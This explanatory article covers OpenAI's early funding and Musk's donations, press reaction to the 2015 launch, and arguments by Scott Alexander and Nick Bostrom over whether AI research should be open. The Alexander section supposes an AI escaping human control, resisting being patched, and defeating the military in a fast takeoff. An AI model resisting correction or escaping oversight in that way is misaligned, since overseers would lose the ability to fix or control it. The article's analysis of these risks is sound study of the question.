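Income was low in 2016 partly because some of the money had not reached OpenAI yet. OpenAI had no tax exemption until that November, so Musk at first gave through YC Org, one of Y Combinator's nonprofits, and he was still doing so in 2017. He gave about $15 million in 2016, and YC Org passed $10 million of that to OpenAI the same year. Almost all the rest of OpenAI's 2016 income came from Altman's forgiven loan of nearly $3.8 million.

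OpenAI's computing costs rose about thirteenfold in two years. By 2018 it was spending almost as much on cloud services as the founders had budgeted for all its expenses. In February of that year it agreed to spend at least $63 million with Google over two years, and it had spent it all by the summer of 2019, according to TechCrunch.

The founders had wrongly assumed that the laboratory would stay cheap. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever later estimated that building AGI would cost $10 billion, according to OpenAI's counterclaims. Even if paid in full, the pledge would have covered only a tenth of that, so OpenAI's leaders turned to investors.

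### How much Musk gave

Musk has given different figures for his own donations. In March 2023 he tweeted that he had donated about $100 million, as Fortune (2023) reported, and a week later he called it "the first $100M". That May he told CNBC it was around $50 million. In a 2024 amended complaint, his lawyers put the total at more than $44 million in cash, with the last payment in September 2020, according to The Hans India's *I’m a fool essentially providing free funding to OpenAI*. In April 2026, after the judge told him to answer the question, he testified, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million."

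Other people's estimates varied too, mostly because of the route the money took.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Musk's donations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | Musk, on Twitter | about $100 million |
| May 2023 | Musk, to CNBC | on the order of $50 million |
| May 2023 | TechCrunch | about $15 million traceable; probably no more than $57.4 million |
| March 2024 | OpenAI | under $45 million |
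| 2024 | Musk's amended complaint | more than $44 million |
| April 2026 | Musk, under oath | $38 million |

YC Org acted as a "fiscal sponsor", an existing charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project without its own tax exemption. The sponsor legally owns the money and decides where it goes. The arrangement confused even Musk. In July 2016 Jared Birchall, Musk's money manager, told him that the first quarterly gift had not gone out because OpenAI had no legal entity ready to receive it. "So I haven't sent anything to OpenAI?" Musk wrote, adding that his credibility was at stake. Birchall reassured him that the money had since gone through another charity.

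Musk also gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor pays money into such a fund, takes the tax deduction immediately and later recommends which charities should receive grants. The fund owns the money and can refuse a recommendation, though it seldom has reason to. Because public filings name the fund, not the donor behind each grant, a search for Musk's name will miss most of what he gave this way.

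To estimate the most Musk was likely to have given, TechCrunch added up every gift it could trace to someone else, which came to $75.8 million, and subtracted that from the total of $133.2 million. This left $57.4 million, on the generous assumption that every donor with no published gift had given nothing. The method could not show how much he actually gave, but it showed that the $100 million figure was wrong. According to Robertson, Musk's deposition indicated that he had been mistaken about that number.

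The evidence supports the $38 million figure fairly well. In August 2017 Birchall confirmed in an email that Musk had given $15.4 million in 2016 and $16 million so far in 2017, a total of $31.4 million. The 2016 figure agrees with an audited statement that TechCrunch found, which shows that $15 million of YC Org's income that year came from a single contributor. After August 2017 Musk's contributions were mainly rent for OpenAI's office, the Pioneer Building in San Francisco. He paid $175,000 a month in 2017. At that rate, another three years would have cost roughly $6 million and brought his total to between $37 million and $38 million. According to The Verge's *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*, he remembered the rent as about $3 million a year, which would make the total about $40 million.

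The earlier figure of $44 million is harder to explain. Part of the gap is in 2017, for which Musk claimed nearly $20 million in his complaint. The lower figure of $38 million is probably more accurate. Musk gave it under oath, Birchall took the jury through a summary of about 60 donations, and Musk would have gained by claiming more. DW reported that his damages expert also used $38 million while arguing that Musk's early help entitled him to between $65.5 billion and $109.43 billion of OpenAI's value.

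Some of the gifts were not cash for research. Musk was personally responsible for the lease on the Pioneer Building. He thought of it as his foundation's property, where OpenAI would share space with Neuralink, his brain-implant company. The two tenants later argued over shared costs, and in January 2019 Musk offered OpenAI $1.25 million to settle its bills for 2017 and 2018. He also gave four Tesla cars worth about $250,000. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that he testified the cars were gifts to individuals, although his lawyers had already agreed with OpenAI's that they were a donation to OpenAI. OpenAI recorded the cars as pay for the employees who received them.

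Musk's share of all donations was therefore about 29%, which undercuts his complaint to Altman in 2022 that he had provided almost all of the "seed" money and most of what followed. But he is right about the beginning, since he gave about four times as much as Altman in 2016, and his gifts through August 2017 equaled about two thirds of what OpenAI took in during all of 2016 and 2017.

### What the other donors gave

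Most of the other announced donors gave little or left no public record of a gift.

| Announced donor | Known gifts |
| --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | about $38 million |
| Reid Hoffman | about $11 million, through his foundation |
| Sam Altman | $3.78 million, a loan that he forgave with interest |
| Amazon Web Services | cloud services; at least $800,000 together with Microsoft |
| Infosys | confirmed a gift but not its size |
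| Greg Brockman | OpenAI would not give details |
| Jessica Livingston | OpenAI would not give details |
| Peter Thiel | no gift on record |
| YC Research | nothing, according to tax filings |

All the figures except Musk's come from TechCrunch. The article is unclear about whether Hoffman's foundation gave $5 million in total over 2017 and 2018 or $5 million each year, on top of $1 million through YC Org. But its total for donors other than Musk adds up only if the foundation gave $5 million each year.

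Altman's contribution is also a little puzzling. OpenAI told the IRS in September 2016 that he had lent it $10 million, exactly his share of that year's budget, but the loan he forgave was only $3.75 million before interest. OpenAI may have repaid the rest, or he may never have lent the full amount. Either way, his known gifts come to about an eighth of the $30 million he was expected to give over three years.

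The corporate gifts show how far recorded donations could fall short of what was promised. In August 2016 Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million donation of computing over three years, apparently from Microsoft. He wanted to leave Amazon, one of the announced donors, because it was demanding too much marketing in return. Musk asked to see the exact terms and warned him that "Gifts are only as good as the T&C." TechCrunch could identify only about $800,000 in cloud services donated by the two companies combined, though neither would disclose the full amount.

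Donors who were not on the December 2015 list gave more than most of those who were. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, announced a $30 million grant in 2017 and paid it in three yearly instalments of $10 million. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The money came through a nonprofit controlled by Dustin Moskovitz, whom Altman had once wanted as one of his five trustees. Another $30 million came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds, so the donor's name is not public. OpenAI also said that six people who joined its board after Musk left had all donated, but would not say how much. If Musk's figure of $38 million is right, about $19 million of the total has no known source.

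The announcement attributed the $1 billion pledge to "these funders", so the fairest comparison counts only gifts from the nine it named. Their known gifts total about $54 million, or 5% of the pledge. Even if they also made all the anonymous donations, they cannot have given much more than $103 million.

### Why the money stopped

Musk made his last quarterly payment of $5 million in May 2017. In August Birchall told him that he had "held off" on the next payment and asked whether to keep withholding it, and Musk said yes. This was during the negotiations over a for-profit company, some weeks before Musk wrote that he would no longer fund OpenAI. In another email, which the jury saw, Birchall wrote that the payment had been ready when he learned that funding was "on pause" until Brockman and Sutskever "came to terms on the right path moving forward". According to OpenAI, Hoffman then covered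 salaries and running costs.

OpenAI says Musk demanded control, its other leaders refused, and he abandoned his pledge. Birchall's emails support much of this explanation, since they show that Musk withheld money while he was bargaining.

Musk testified that he had become worried about OpenAI's direction in 2017 and lost trust in the team. He also said that he had contributed his reputation and ideas, and that without him OpenAI "would not exist". His email of September 2017 supports his claim about losing trust, because in it he feared being "a fool" who was paying for other people's startup. But in November 2018, before the lawsuit, he gave a different reason. He told Gabe Newell, the co-founder of the video game company Valve, that he had lost confidence that OpenAI could "muster the resources" to be a counterweight to Google, and that he had decided to try through Tesla instead. This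 complaint is strange because Musk had promised to cover any shortfall. But by that December he thought OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year, so he may have felt that paying the rest of the original pledge would achieve nothing.

Musk also told the jury that he gave more than $10 million after the others reassured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Those reassurances followed the quarrel of September 2017, but by Birchall's figures only about $6.6 million of the $38 million came after August. Musk kept paying rent until 2020, more than two years after he left the board.

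The other announced donors may have given so little partly because they could soon invest in OpenAI instead. Hoffman's foundation put $50 million into the for-profit company in 2018, more than four times what it had given to the charity. OpenAI might also have been able to raise more in donations. In September 2017 Altman told one of Musk's aides, Shivon Zilis, that Karnofsky was annoyed by the plan for a for-profit and had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. That account is second-hand and includes no figure, and donors were unlikely to give billions a year.

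### What "committed" was worth

Donors can commit money by putting it in an account that the charity will later control, signing a schedule of payments, or simply saying that they intend to give. Musk's email was a statement of intent, though an unusually emphatic one. It gave no dates or yearly amounts, and he sent it sixteen days before OpenAI existed as a legal entity that could hold him to it.

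American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a charity, particularly if the charity has spent money in reliance on it. OpenAI might have argued that it hired people because Musk had guaranteed the funding. The case would have been difficult because OpenAI's leaders asked him for only $20 million a year and do not seem to have demanded the balance before they decided to look for investors. When OpenAI did sue Musk, it complained that he had never honoured the pledge, but it sued over his attacks on the company and his 2025 takeover bid, not for the missing money. The lack of a contract also hurt Musk, who acknowledged that he had none with OpenAI setting terms for his donations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026).

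OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk "did not make any cash donations to OpenAI", because the donor-advised funds and YC Org had owned the money before passing it on. But OpenAI had said in March 2024 that it raised just under $45 million "from Elon". Both descriptions are defensible, since the lawyers were discussing legal ownership and the earlier statement described where the money originally came from. The legal argument doesn't help in judging the pledge, because Musk chose where the money went and everyone at OpenAI knew it came from him.

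OpenAI's accountants evidently did not regard the billion-dollar pledge as an unconditional promise. Under American accounting rules, a charity with audited accounts generally has to record an unconditional promise of money as income when it receives the promise, even if the cash will come years later. OpenAI recorded about $13 million in donations for 2016 and $133.2 million in all.

Musk may well have meant what he wrote in November 2015, and he was rich enough to pay. But the announcement gave readers good reason to think that nine funders had each promised a share of the billion dollars. Eleven weeks later, Altman expected $15 million over three years from seven of them, which suggests that they had made no such promises.

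## How the press and AI researchers received the launch

Reporters had little to work from besides the announcement, and Musk had drafted its opening expecting them to quote it. He sent the draft to Altman on 8 December, writing that it "will be what everyone reads and what the press mostly quotes", according to the *OpenAI email archives*. Popular Science, AFP and MIT Technology Review all quoted from it within a day of the launch. Most of the coverage was friendly, and the harder questions came mainly from people who already studied AI or its ethics.

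### How reporters framed the launch

Many outlets treated the launch as a story about famous rich people. AFP's headline on 12 December was about "tech titans" and their billion dollars. On 16 December Fortune (2015) called the project a "feel-good effort" by Musk and "fellow tech kingpins", and said it hinted at Silicon Valley's priorities. Musk had expected his role to be news. According to the trial exhibits that Field lists, he told Altman in November that he would have to "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement", and that this would surprise many people.

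Other writers presented OpenAI as a defence against dangerous AI. MIT Technology Review wrote on 12 December that people had worried a lot about super-intelligent machines but made little practical effort to deal with them, and described OpenAI as an exception. The Kurzweil Library described the plan as open-sourcing AI "to prevent an AI superpower takeover". This fairly summarised what Musk and Altman were telling interviewers, but readers could easily have concluded that the laboratory would study how to make AI safe. Karpathy told Fan in December that "we're not currently actively working on AI safety". He said that much of the research the team had in mind looked conventional, and that OpenAI's general philosophy was most similar to DeepMind's.

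Popular Science presented OpenAI as a challenge to the big technology companies, calling it "another player in town" in a field dominated by companies like Google and Facebook and by research universities. In Fortune the same day, Higginbotham contrasted OpenAI with laboratories whose work is "ultimately guided by commercial interests", naming Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu. The magazine GOOD hoped that a "more democratic approach" to research would serve people and the planet as well as investors.

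The announcement names no competitor, but these writers correctly inferred the rivalry. About three hours after the launch, Musk wrote to the new team that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well". But neither Popular Science nor Higginbotham mentioned DeepMind, the laboratory that worried Musk most.

Hardly anyone described the launch as a way of recruiting researchers, though Musk had privately called that its whole point. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning who chaired that year's NIPS conference, came closest. He wrote in *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (The Guardian, 14 December 2015) that OpenAI had timed its announcement to coincide with the conference, and that Google, Facebook and OpenAI had all held parties there with open bars to entice "the latest and brightest minds". The general press first told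 the full story of the recruiting the following April, in a Wired article by Cade Metz.

### A billion dollars given, or a billion promised

Several outlets wrote as if OpenAI already had the $1 billion that its funders had only "committed". The Next Web did so on launch day, and CIO Dive, citing NBC News, reported that the backers had "collectively donated" the sum. An Indian news agency made the same mistake in *OpenAI is opportunity to do something about AI*, published in Business Standard.

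Other reporters were more careful. Levy (2015) was the most precise about timing in *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers*, the introduction to his interview with Musk and Altman. Lashinsky (2015) treated the $1 billion as an upper limit in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*.

| Writer or outlet | Date in December 2015 | Description of the $1 billion | In hand or promised |
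| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higginbotham | 11 | "the $1 billion donated" | In hand |
| The Next Web | 11 | "nearly $1 billion in funding" | In hand |
| Popular Science | 11 | backers "claim to have garnered" it | In hand, on the backers' word |
| Levy | 11 | pledged, "to be paid over a long time period" | Promised |
| AFP | 12 | backers "have pledged" it | Promised |
| Business Standard | 14 | OpenAI "received $1 billion donation" | In hand |
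| Lashinsky | 14 | founders will spend "up to $1 billion" | Promised |
| Fortune | 16 | backers "committed $1 billion" | Promised |

Fortune appears on both sides, since Higginbotham and Lashinsky both wrote for it. So the mistake probably came from haste more than from anything the founders told reporters, although they had picked a number that would look good in a headline. For comparison, the Kurzweil Library mentioned that Toyota had recently promised $1 billion for AI and robotics research over five years. Unlike Toyota, OpenAI had not given a timetable.

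Some reports also said the backers were investing in OpenAI. Higginbotham used the word, as did ETCentric's *Silicon Valley Titans Invest $1 Billion to Establish AI Non-Profit*, a summary of the New York Times story. But the backers were donating to a charity, and donors to a charity get no shares. The confusion persisted into February 2026, when a reporter asked Vishal Sikka, the former head of Infosys, whether Infosys's early investment could have multiplied in value. He had to explain that it had made a donation, according to The Tribune's *Vishal Sikka clarifies 2015 proposed investment in OpenAI amid missed opportunity debate*.

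### What AI researchers thought

Lawrence called OpenAI's plan to publish its code and papers "admirable" and wrote that the wider research community was already excited. He had just chaired the field's main conference, so he was well placed to know. Karpathy, who had an interest in making OpenAI sound popular, told Fan that dozens of places had written to offer help, including computing power, which he thought would be "unthinkable" for a company. Hardware makers were friendly too. In April 2016 Musk asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, whether OpenAI could buy an early unit of a new supercomputer, and Huang, who stood to gain a sale, promised it one of the first.

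Lawrence doubted that open code would achieve much. He compared a machine-learning program to a recipe. The programmer supplies a method for learning, but what the finished system can do also depends on the data, just as a cake depends on its ingredients. He thought Google and Facebook probably shared their code so freely because they kept their data centres and their enormous stores of information about users. OpenAI was starting with excellent researchers but no obvious source of data, and he expected that building a system for sharing data would be harder than sharing algorithms.

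Karpathy also thought that the big companies gave away less than they seemed to, but for a different reason. He told Fan that tools like Google's TensorFlow were "tiny specks" of the companies' research, and that the companies did not release all their results. If he was right, a laboratory that published everything would add something even if it had no data to share. Lawrence would presumably have answered that other people could do little with the results without data.

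OpenAI had partial answers to the data problem. In November, Musk had offered it "insane amounts of real world sensor data" from Tesla's cars, though the public did not know this. Karpathy thought the team could go quite far with public datasets and ones it made itself. A program that learns a game by playing it also produces its own data, which suited OpenAI because its first research goal was reinforcement learning. Lawrence was right that algorithms alone would not be enough, but the more urgent shortage was computing power, as Sutskever's request for more GPUs in 2017 showed.

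Musk seems to have worried about the doubters. In February 2016 he told the team that OpenAI needed to achieve something significant within six to nine months "to show that we are for real", so that "key talent around the world" would notice.

Some people thought the danger of AI was exaggerated. A writer for MIT Technology Review spent the week at the NIPS conference and noticed that many researchers were starting to think about AI's long-term effects. One symposium covered ethical questions, from unemployment to human survival. But most of the conference was about new mathematical methods, which seemed to pose little threat to humanity. The writer thought researchers would need much more than deep learning to build a machine with even a toddler's intelligence.

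Lashinsky was not frightened either, and cited Oren Etzioni, who ran Paul Allen's AI institute and had argued against Nick Bostrom that AI "won't exterminate us". Etzioni said this in March, nine months before OpenAI existed, so it is only indirect evidence of how researchers received the launch. In April 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "farfetched" and much less likely to come true than disasters from disease or violence, but this is also indirect evidence, because he was talking about Musk and not OpenAI. A researcher could easily think the fears silly and still welcome the laboratory. Karpathy himself saw no threat from AI in the next five or ten years, apart from what one might expect from relying more on automation.

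### The groups already worried about AI

MIRI called OpenAI's launch the biggest news of the month. The post's writer had been talking to Altman and Brockman while they put the team together, and hoped the two organisations would collaborate. The writer was "excited" and "optimistic" that OpenAI would produce research on alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

In November 2021 the author added a note calling that passage potentially misleading. The note describes the author's feelings in 2015 as "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism", and explains that the author had thought of OpenAI as mainly an organisation for making AI more capable. The author's memory may have shifted in six years, and by 2021 there was more to be pessimistic about. Still, a small institute hoping to influence a rich newcomer had good reason to be polite in 2015. The same post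 celebrated a grant of $15 million over ten years for a new Cambridge-led centre on the future of AI, and OpenAI had just announced a sum more than 60 times as large. MIRI's praise is therefore weak evidence that people worried about AI approved of the plan.

The Future of Life Institute was more reserved. On launch day it reprinted the OpenAI announcement without comment. Six days later it republished Slate Star Codex's essay attacking the plan, and on 21 December it republished Fan's interview with Karpathy. According to The Kurzweil Library, Musk was the institute's principal funder, which may explain why it offered no opinion of its own. It deserves some credit for publishing a critic of his new project.

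People concerned with AI's effects on society asked who would be in charge. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, noted that OpenAI wanted "a good outcome for all" and asked, "who gets to define what the good outcome is?" He pointed out that some backers were known for libertarian views that the public might not share. He also thought that removing the profit motive would not by itself prevent problems, according to an extract in Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What Will It Take to Build a Virtuous AI* (2015). Higginbotham was glad that OpenAI existed but regretted that it involved nobody from outside the technology industry. She would have liked it to include people from Washington and activists who believed that biased software had already harmed their communities.

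### Why Infosys gave money

Sikka explained his reasons for backing OpenAI in a blog post on 14 December. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, one of his heroes, had complained that the field was making no fundamental progress, and Sikka saw OpenAI as a chance to do something about it. He wanted research that went beyond "identifying dancing cats in videos". He also had a business reason, since Infosys employed about 150,000 software engineers and he expected AI to automate much of the work they did for clients.

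Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence is for all* quotes Sikka's account of a conversation in which Altman asked him whether he would mind if the laboratory was "untethered" and produced results in the general interest of humanity. Sikka replied that he would support it only "if such an openness was a fundamental requirement". He also wrote that complex systems should be open for people to use, extend and learn about, because otherwise "we end up praying to" them. This is one of the few donor statements from the time about what the money was for, and it shows that at least one of the nine funders regarded openness as a condition. But Sikka used "openness" to mean several things, including the laboratory's independence, and he did not say that OpenAI had to publish all its code.

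The article's headline named Sikka, and its subheading read "Commits $1 billion for OpenAI", which made it look as if Infosys was providing all the money.

### What the coverage missed

Reporters could not have known about Musk's private offer to cover whatever the other donors did not give. They could have tested the billion-dollar figure by asking how much each donor had promised, but Higginbotham, AFP and Popular Science gave no breakdown. In an email to Huang the following April, Musk described OpenAI more candidly than the announcement had, as a nonprofit "funded by me and a few others".

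The limits on openness were easier to find, since Karpathy had mentioned them to Fan within days of the launch. When a Wired fact-checker asked about the policy in March 2016, Brockman drafted a reply saying that giving away research was the best approach "in the short term", but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Sutskever had gone further in private, writing on 2 January that it would make sense to become "less open" as the team got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. Even so, according to ETCentric's summary, the New York Times story described the long-term goal as an open-source AGI, and most readers probably came away with that simpler version.

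Lin had asked who would define a good outcome. The founders' emails also show that Altman planned to leave such decisions to a small board that included himself and Musk. The board still had no outsiders in August 2017, so Higginbotham's complaint remained justified.

Musk had more doubts about the project than most of the coverage suggested. He told Huang that its goal was to develop safe AGI, and added in brackets, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

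## The argument that open AI research would be dangerous

Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published the best-known case against OpenAI's plan, "Should AI Be Open?" He accepted Altman's statement that everything the laboratory developed would be available to everyone. Alexander agreed with Musk that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and thought this was a reason not to share it freely.

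### Alexander's argument, step by step

He began with a parable set in 1920, in which some rich and thoughtful people realise that one country could corner the world's uranium and rule everybody with atomic bombs. Their physicists find a way to make a bomb from Model T car parts, without uranium. Anyone can build it, but a small mistake in building it destroys half the planet. The group posts the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed. They were right to fear a monopoly, but they overlooked the risk of accidents.

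In the AI version, Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral are racing to build an AI. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed one could escape human control, and will test for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first, and would win if they were evenly matched, because testing takes time. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, who would then be far enough ahead to test properly. But if Dr. Good publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can download it, skip the tests and switch the machine on, so the pace for everyone depends on the most careless person with a big enough computer.

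The argument needs several assumptions, and Alexander defended some of them much better than others.

**Takeoff is hard.** Alexander imagined an AI going from as clever as a cow on 1 January to building a ring around the sun by 1 February. He noted that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He thought that once programmers had the basic principles, they might reach superhuman intelligence just by simulating more neurons. These are analogies, and evolution's timetable is a poor guide to how long engineers will need. Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan made the most sense if takeoff is slow, since there would probably be many AIs of similar ability and time to adjust them, and the main worry would be who controls them. Progress since 2015 has looked more like the slow case, though this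 does not rule out a sudden jump later.

The argument assumes that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. Alexander wrote that Google Maps, after years of work and with millions of users, still occasionally directs someone to drive off a cliff. Google can patch Maps, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist being patched. Tests on a system as intelligent as a cow would also reveal little about how a superhuman one would behave. If the assumption is false, Dr. Amoral, Alexander's hypothetical careless developer, gains nothing by being careless, and the remaining danger is deliberate misuse. If control is hard but takeoff is slow, Dr. Amoral still has an advantage, but other people have some chance to notice the trouble and respond.

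The argument against openness assumes that a careful developer would otherwise be ahead, since secrecy protects nobody if the leader is already careless. Musk believed roughly that Google was a careless leader, and Alexander half agreed. He had talked to people in the field and heard of "various Dr. Amorals" rushing forward, so OpenAI looked to him like "an act of desperation". But publishing is a poor way to overtake Google, because Google can read the papers too. A later essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, adds that DeepMind at least spent something on safety research, while nobody knows who else might build on what OpenAI published.

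The argument assumes that published research would be enough to build a human-level AI. Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin scientist who was petitioning for open AI, disputed this. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would also need large-scale computing. If so, only companies and governments could use the published research, not reckless hobbyists. Sutskever's 2017 guess that the hardware might cost billions of dollars supports Hibbard and weakens the Model T comparison, but a large organisation can also be reckless.

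**Losing control is far worse than a monopoly.** Alexander noted that people were once terrified of Microsoft, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. He expected the government to break up any company that became too powerful. An AI could defeat the American military before anyone reacted only if takeoff were fast, he argued, and in that case sharing the research would be a mistake anyway. He thought even Google taking over the world would be nowhere near as bad as human extinction.

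This last part is the weakest. It relies on a government that stays outside the contest and can still step in, so it gives no reason to worry less about a dictatorship that builds the leading AI itself. It also treats rule by one company as disappointing but tolerable, though it might be impossible to undo. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction would need to know how likely each is, and Alexander gave no probabilities.

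He later seems to have softened his claim about takeoff. In the copy of the Slate Star Codex essay that the Future of Life Institute reposted in December 2015, he wrote that he thought we live in a world where AI becomes superhuman "very quickly, very dangerously". In the version on his blog, he only asks what happens if progress is not slow and control is not easy. The revised claim is easier to defend, since a fair chance of a hard takeoff is enough to justify some caution about publishing.

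Alexander ended by hoping that OpenAI's leaders would "have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Altman had privately proposed one, the safety board that would act as a "second key" for dangerous releases.

### The emails of 2 January 2016

The essay reached OpenAI's founders through Demis Hassabis, who wrote to Musk on 2 January 2016. Internal Tech Emails (2026) reproduces the message from the trial record. After congratulating Musk on landing a Falcon 9 rocket, Hassabis mentioned the interviews in which Musk and Altman had been "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI". He told Musk that openness was no panacea for safety and that there were good arguments that their approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

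Hassabis was not neutral, because OpenAI was competing with DeepMind for researchers. But DeepMind also stood to gain from anything OpenAI published, so he was arguing against a policy that would partly have helped him.

Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues six minutes later, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He first restated Alexander's argument fairly. If takeoff is hard and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous, with an overwhelming amount of hardware, to build an unsafe one. He then made three points about OpenAI:

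- OpenAI should share less of its work as the prospect of real AI came nearer.
- The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science".
- Sharing everything was still "definitely the right strategy" in the short term and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. The whole exchange, from Hassabis's email to Musk's answer, took 59 minutes.

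Sutskever accepted Alexander's reasoning and proposed that OpenAI stop sharing its research in time. This would be difficult in a hard takeoff, the case that worried Alexander, because there would be little warning. A laboratory that waited until it had cow-level AI would have about a month to change its policy, and it could not take back what it had already published. Sutskever's plan could still work if the last steps depended on discoveries that OpenAI had not yet released, and if the team recognised those discoveries when it made them.

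In its March 2024 reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI cited the exchange to argue that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The emails support that quite well for January 2016, when Musk read a plain statement from OpenAI's research director that OpenAI could keep its science secret, and agreed with it. In 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk about the email in court, and also asked whether xAI, Musk's own AI company, had open-sourced its advanced models. Musk answered, "No, but it will," according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

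The exchange is weaker evidence of what the founders had agreed at the launch, three weeks earlier. Sutskever was probably not redefining "open" in response to a rival's complaint, even though he replied within the hour, because Altman had already written in emails in June and October 2015 that he planned to hold some work back. But none of the released emails from before the launch defines "open" as sharing only the benefits. Musk's explanation of the name "Freemind" comes closest, but it is ambiguous.

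A single word is also weak evidence of what Musk thought about each of Sutskever's points. The conversation was private, so it was not seen by recruits who joined so they could publish, or by Vishal Sikka, who had made openness a condition of his support.

In the body of its 2024 post, OpenAI ended its quotation from Sutskever just before the clause about recruitment. That clause is awkward for OpenAI because it makes openness sound like a hiring tactic. Recruitment was probably not the only motive, since Brockman's draft reply to Wired in March 2016 gave a more public-spirited one. But the founders do not seem to have regarded secrecy as wrong in itself. According to The Verge, Brockman told Musk in May 2016 that Google's policy staff feared OpenAI would make closed AI look immoral. He planned to reassure them that it was fine to keep things proprietary, and that OpenAI "may even generate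 revenue ourselves one day".

### Bostrom on what to share and when

Nick Bostrom believed that his *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* was the first academic paper on the question. It came out as a technical report in 2016 and in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017. In it, Bostrom thanks all three founders of DeepMind for their comments and none of OpenAI's founders. He divided openness into parts and considered most of them separately, whereas Alexander had asked whether AI should be open.

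Bostrom thought nearly all the short-term effects of openness were good. Copying software costs almost nothing, so free code lets more people use what already exists. A charity that published its basic research would probably also speed up the field a little. Bostrom also gave a selfish reason for openness that fits Sutskever's email. Talented young researchers want to publish because it makes their reputations, so a laboratory that lets them publish can hire better people.

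His long-term worry was that openness would make the AI race closer. Developers with the same algorithms would differ only in their data and computing power, so more of them would be near the front toward the end. If making a finished AI safe takes six more months, a developer with a two-year lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would have to let a competitor go first. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. With enough competitors close behind, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguards.

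Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself. But he doubted Altman and Musk's claim, made to Steven Levy, that having many AIs would keep people safe. AIs built from the same published code might share the same flaw and fail together. They might also balance one another without protecting humans, much as competition among early humans did not protect the other hominids. And if attack turns out to be much easier than defence, every additional group with the technology adds to the danger.

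| What a laboratory shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science and source code | Spreads useful methods | Leaves no developer far enough ahead to pause | Good early on, risky near the end |
| Safety methods | Outsiders can find and fix risks | May reveal how the AI itself works | "Unambiguously good" if little else leaks |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | May make rivals hurry | Mixed |
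| Goals and governance | Builds trust between rivals | None that he stresses | Generally welcome |

The first row gives some support to Sutskever's plan to start open and close later. Anything published in 2016 would probably have spread anyway by the time AGI was near, so publishing it early does little harm. But Bostrom noticed that if a laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the final product, and that guarantee was one of the main reasons to want openness. OpenAI's founders could not use the same publication policy both to keep the option to close and to make a believable promise against monopoly.

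The table also suggests a criticism of OpenAI that Bostrom did not make. He thought a laboratory could safely be open about its goals and plans, but the founders' most important plan was to become less open over time, and they discussed it mainly in private.

### The case for openness

Not everyone who worried about AI agreed with Alexander. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that the AI safety community was divided, and thought many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values.

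The best safety argument for openness is that outsiders catch mistakes. Bostrom pointed out that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance. A program that plays badly loses games, but an unsafe one may give no sign until it is too late. Independent researchers are less invested in the project and perhaps more likely to work on safety for its own sake, but they must be able to examine the system. Hibbard wanted the public to know what AI was used for and how it worked, and hoped to turn opinion against secret, large-scale projects.

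Openness also gives access to AI to people who could not pay for it, such as students and small laboratories. Alexander thought this benefit was small because software is cheap to copy and companies already give a lot of it away. But a free service is of little use to someone who needs to change the program, or who lives where the company does not offer it.

A laboratory can allow outside scrutiny without publishing everything, by letting selected researchers examine a system under an agreement. Bostrom favoured partial openness of roughly this kind. Partial openness does less to break up a monopoly, because outsiders who can only inspect a powerful AI still have no AI of their own. Most of the disagreement between Alexander and OpenAI's founders is therefore about power. The lead that a careful developer needs in order to pause also lets it dominate everyone else.

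### Open-weight models in 2025 and 2026

The dispute now concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly capable one in January 2025. According to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic now face cheaper competition from DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms, Z.ai and Moonshot. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking and similar tasks, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

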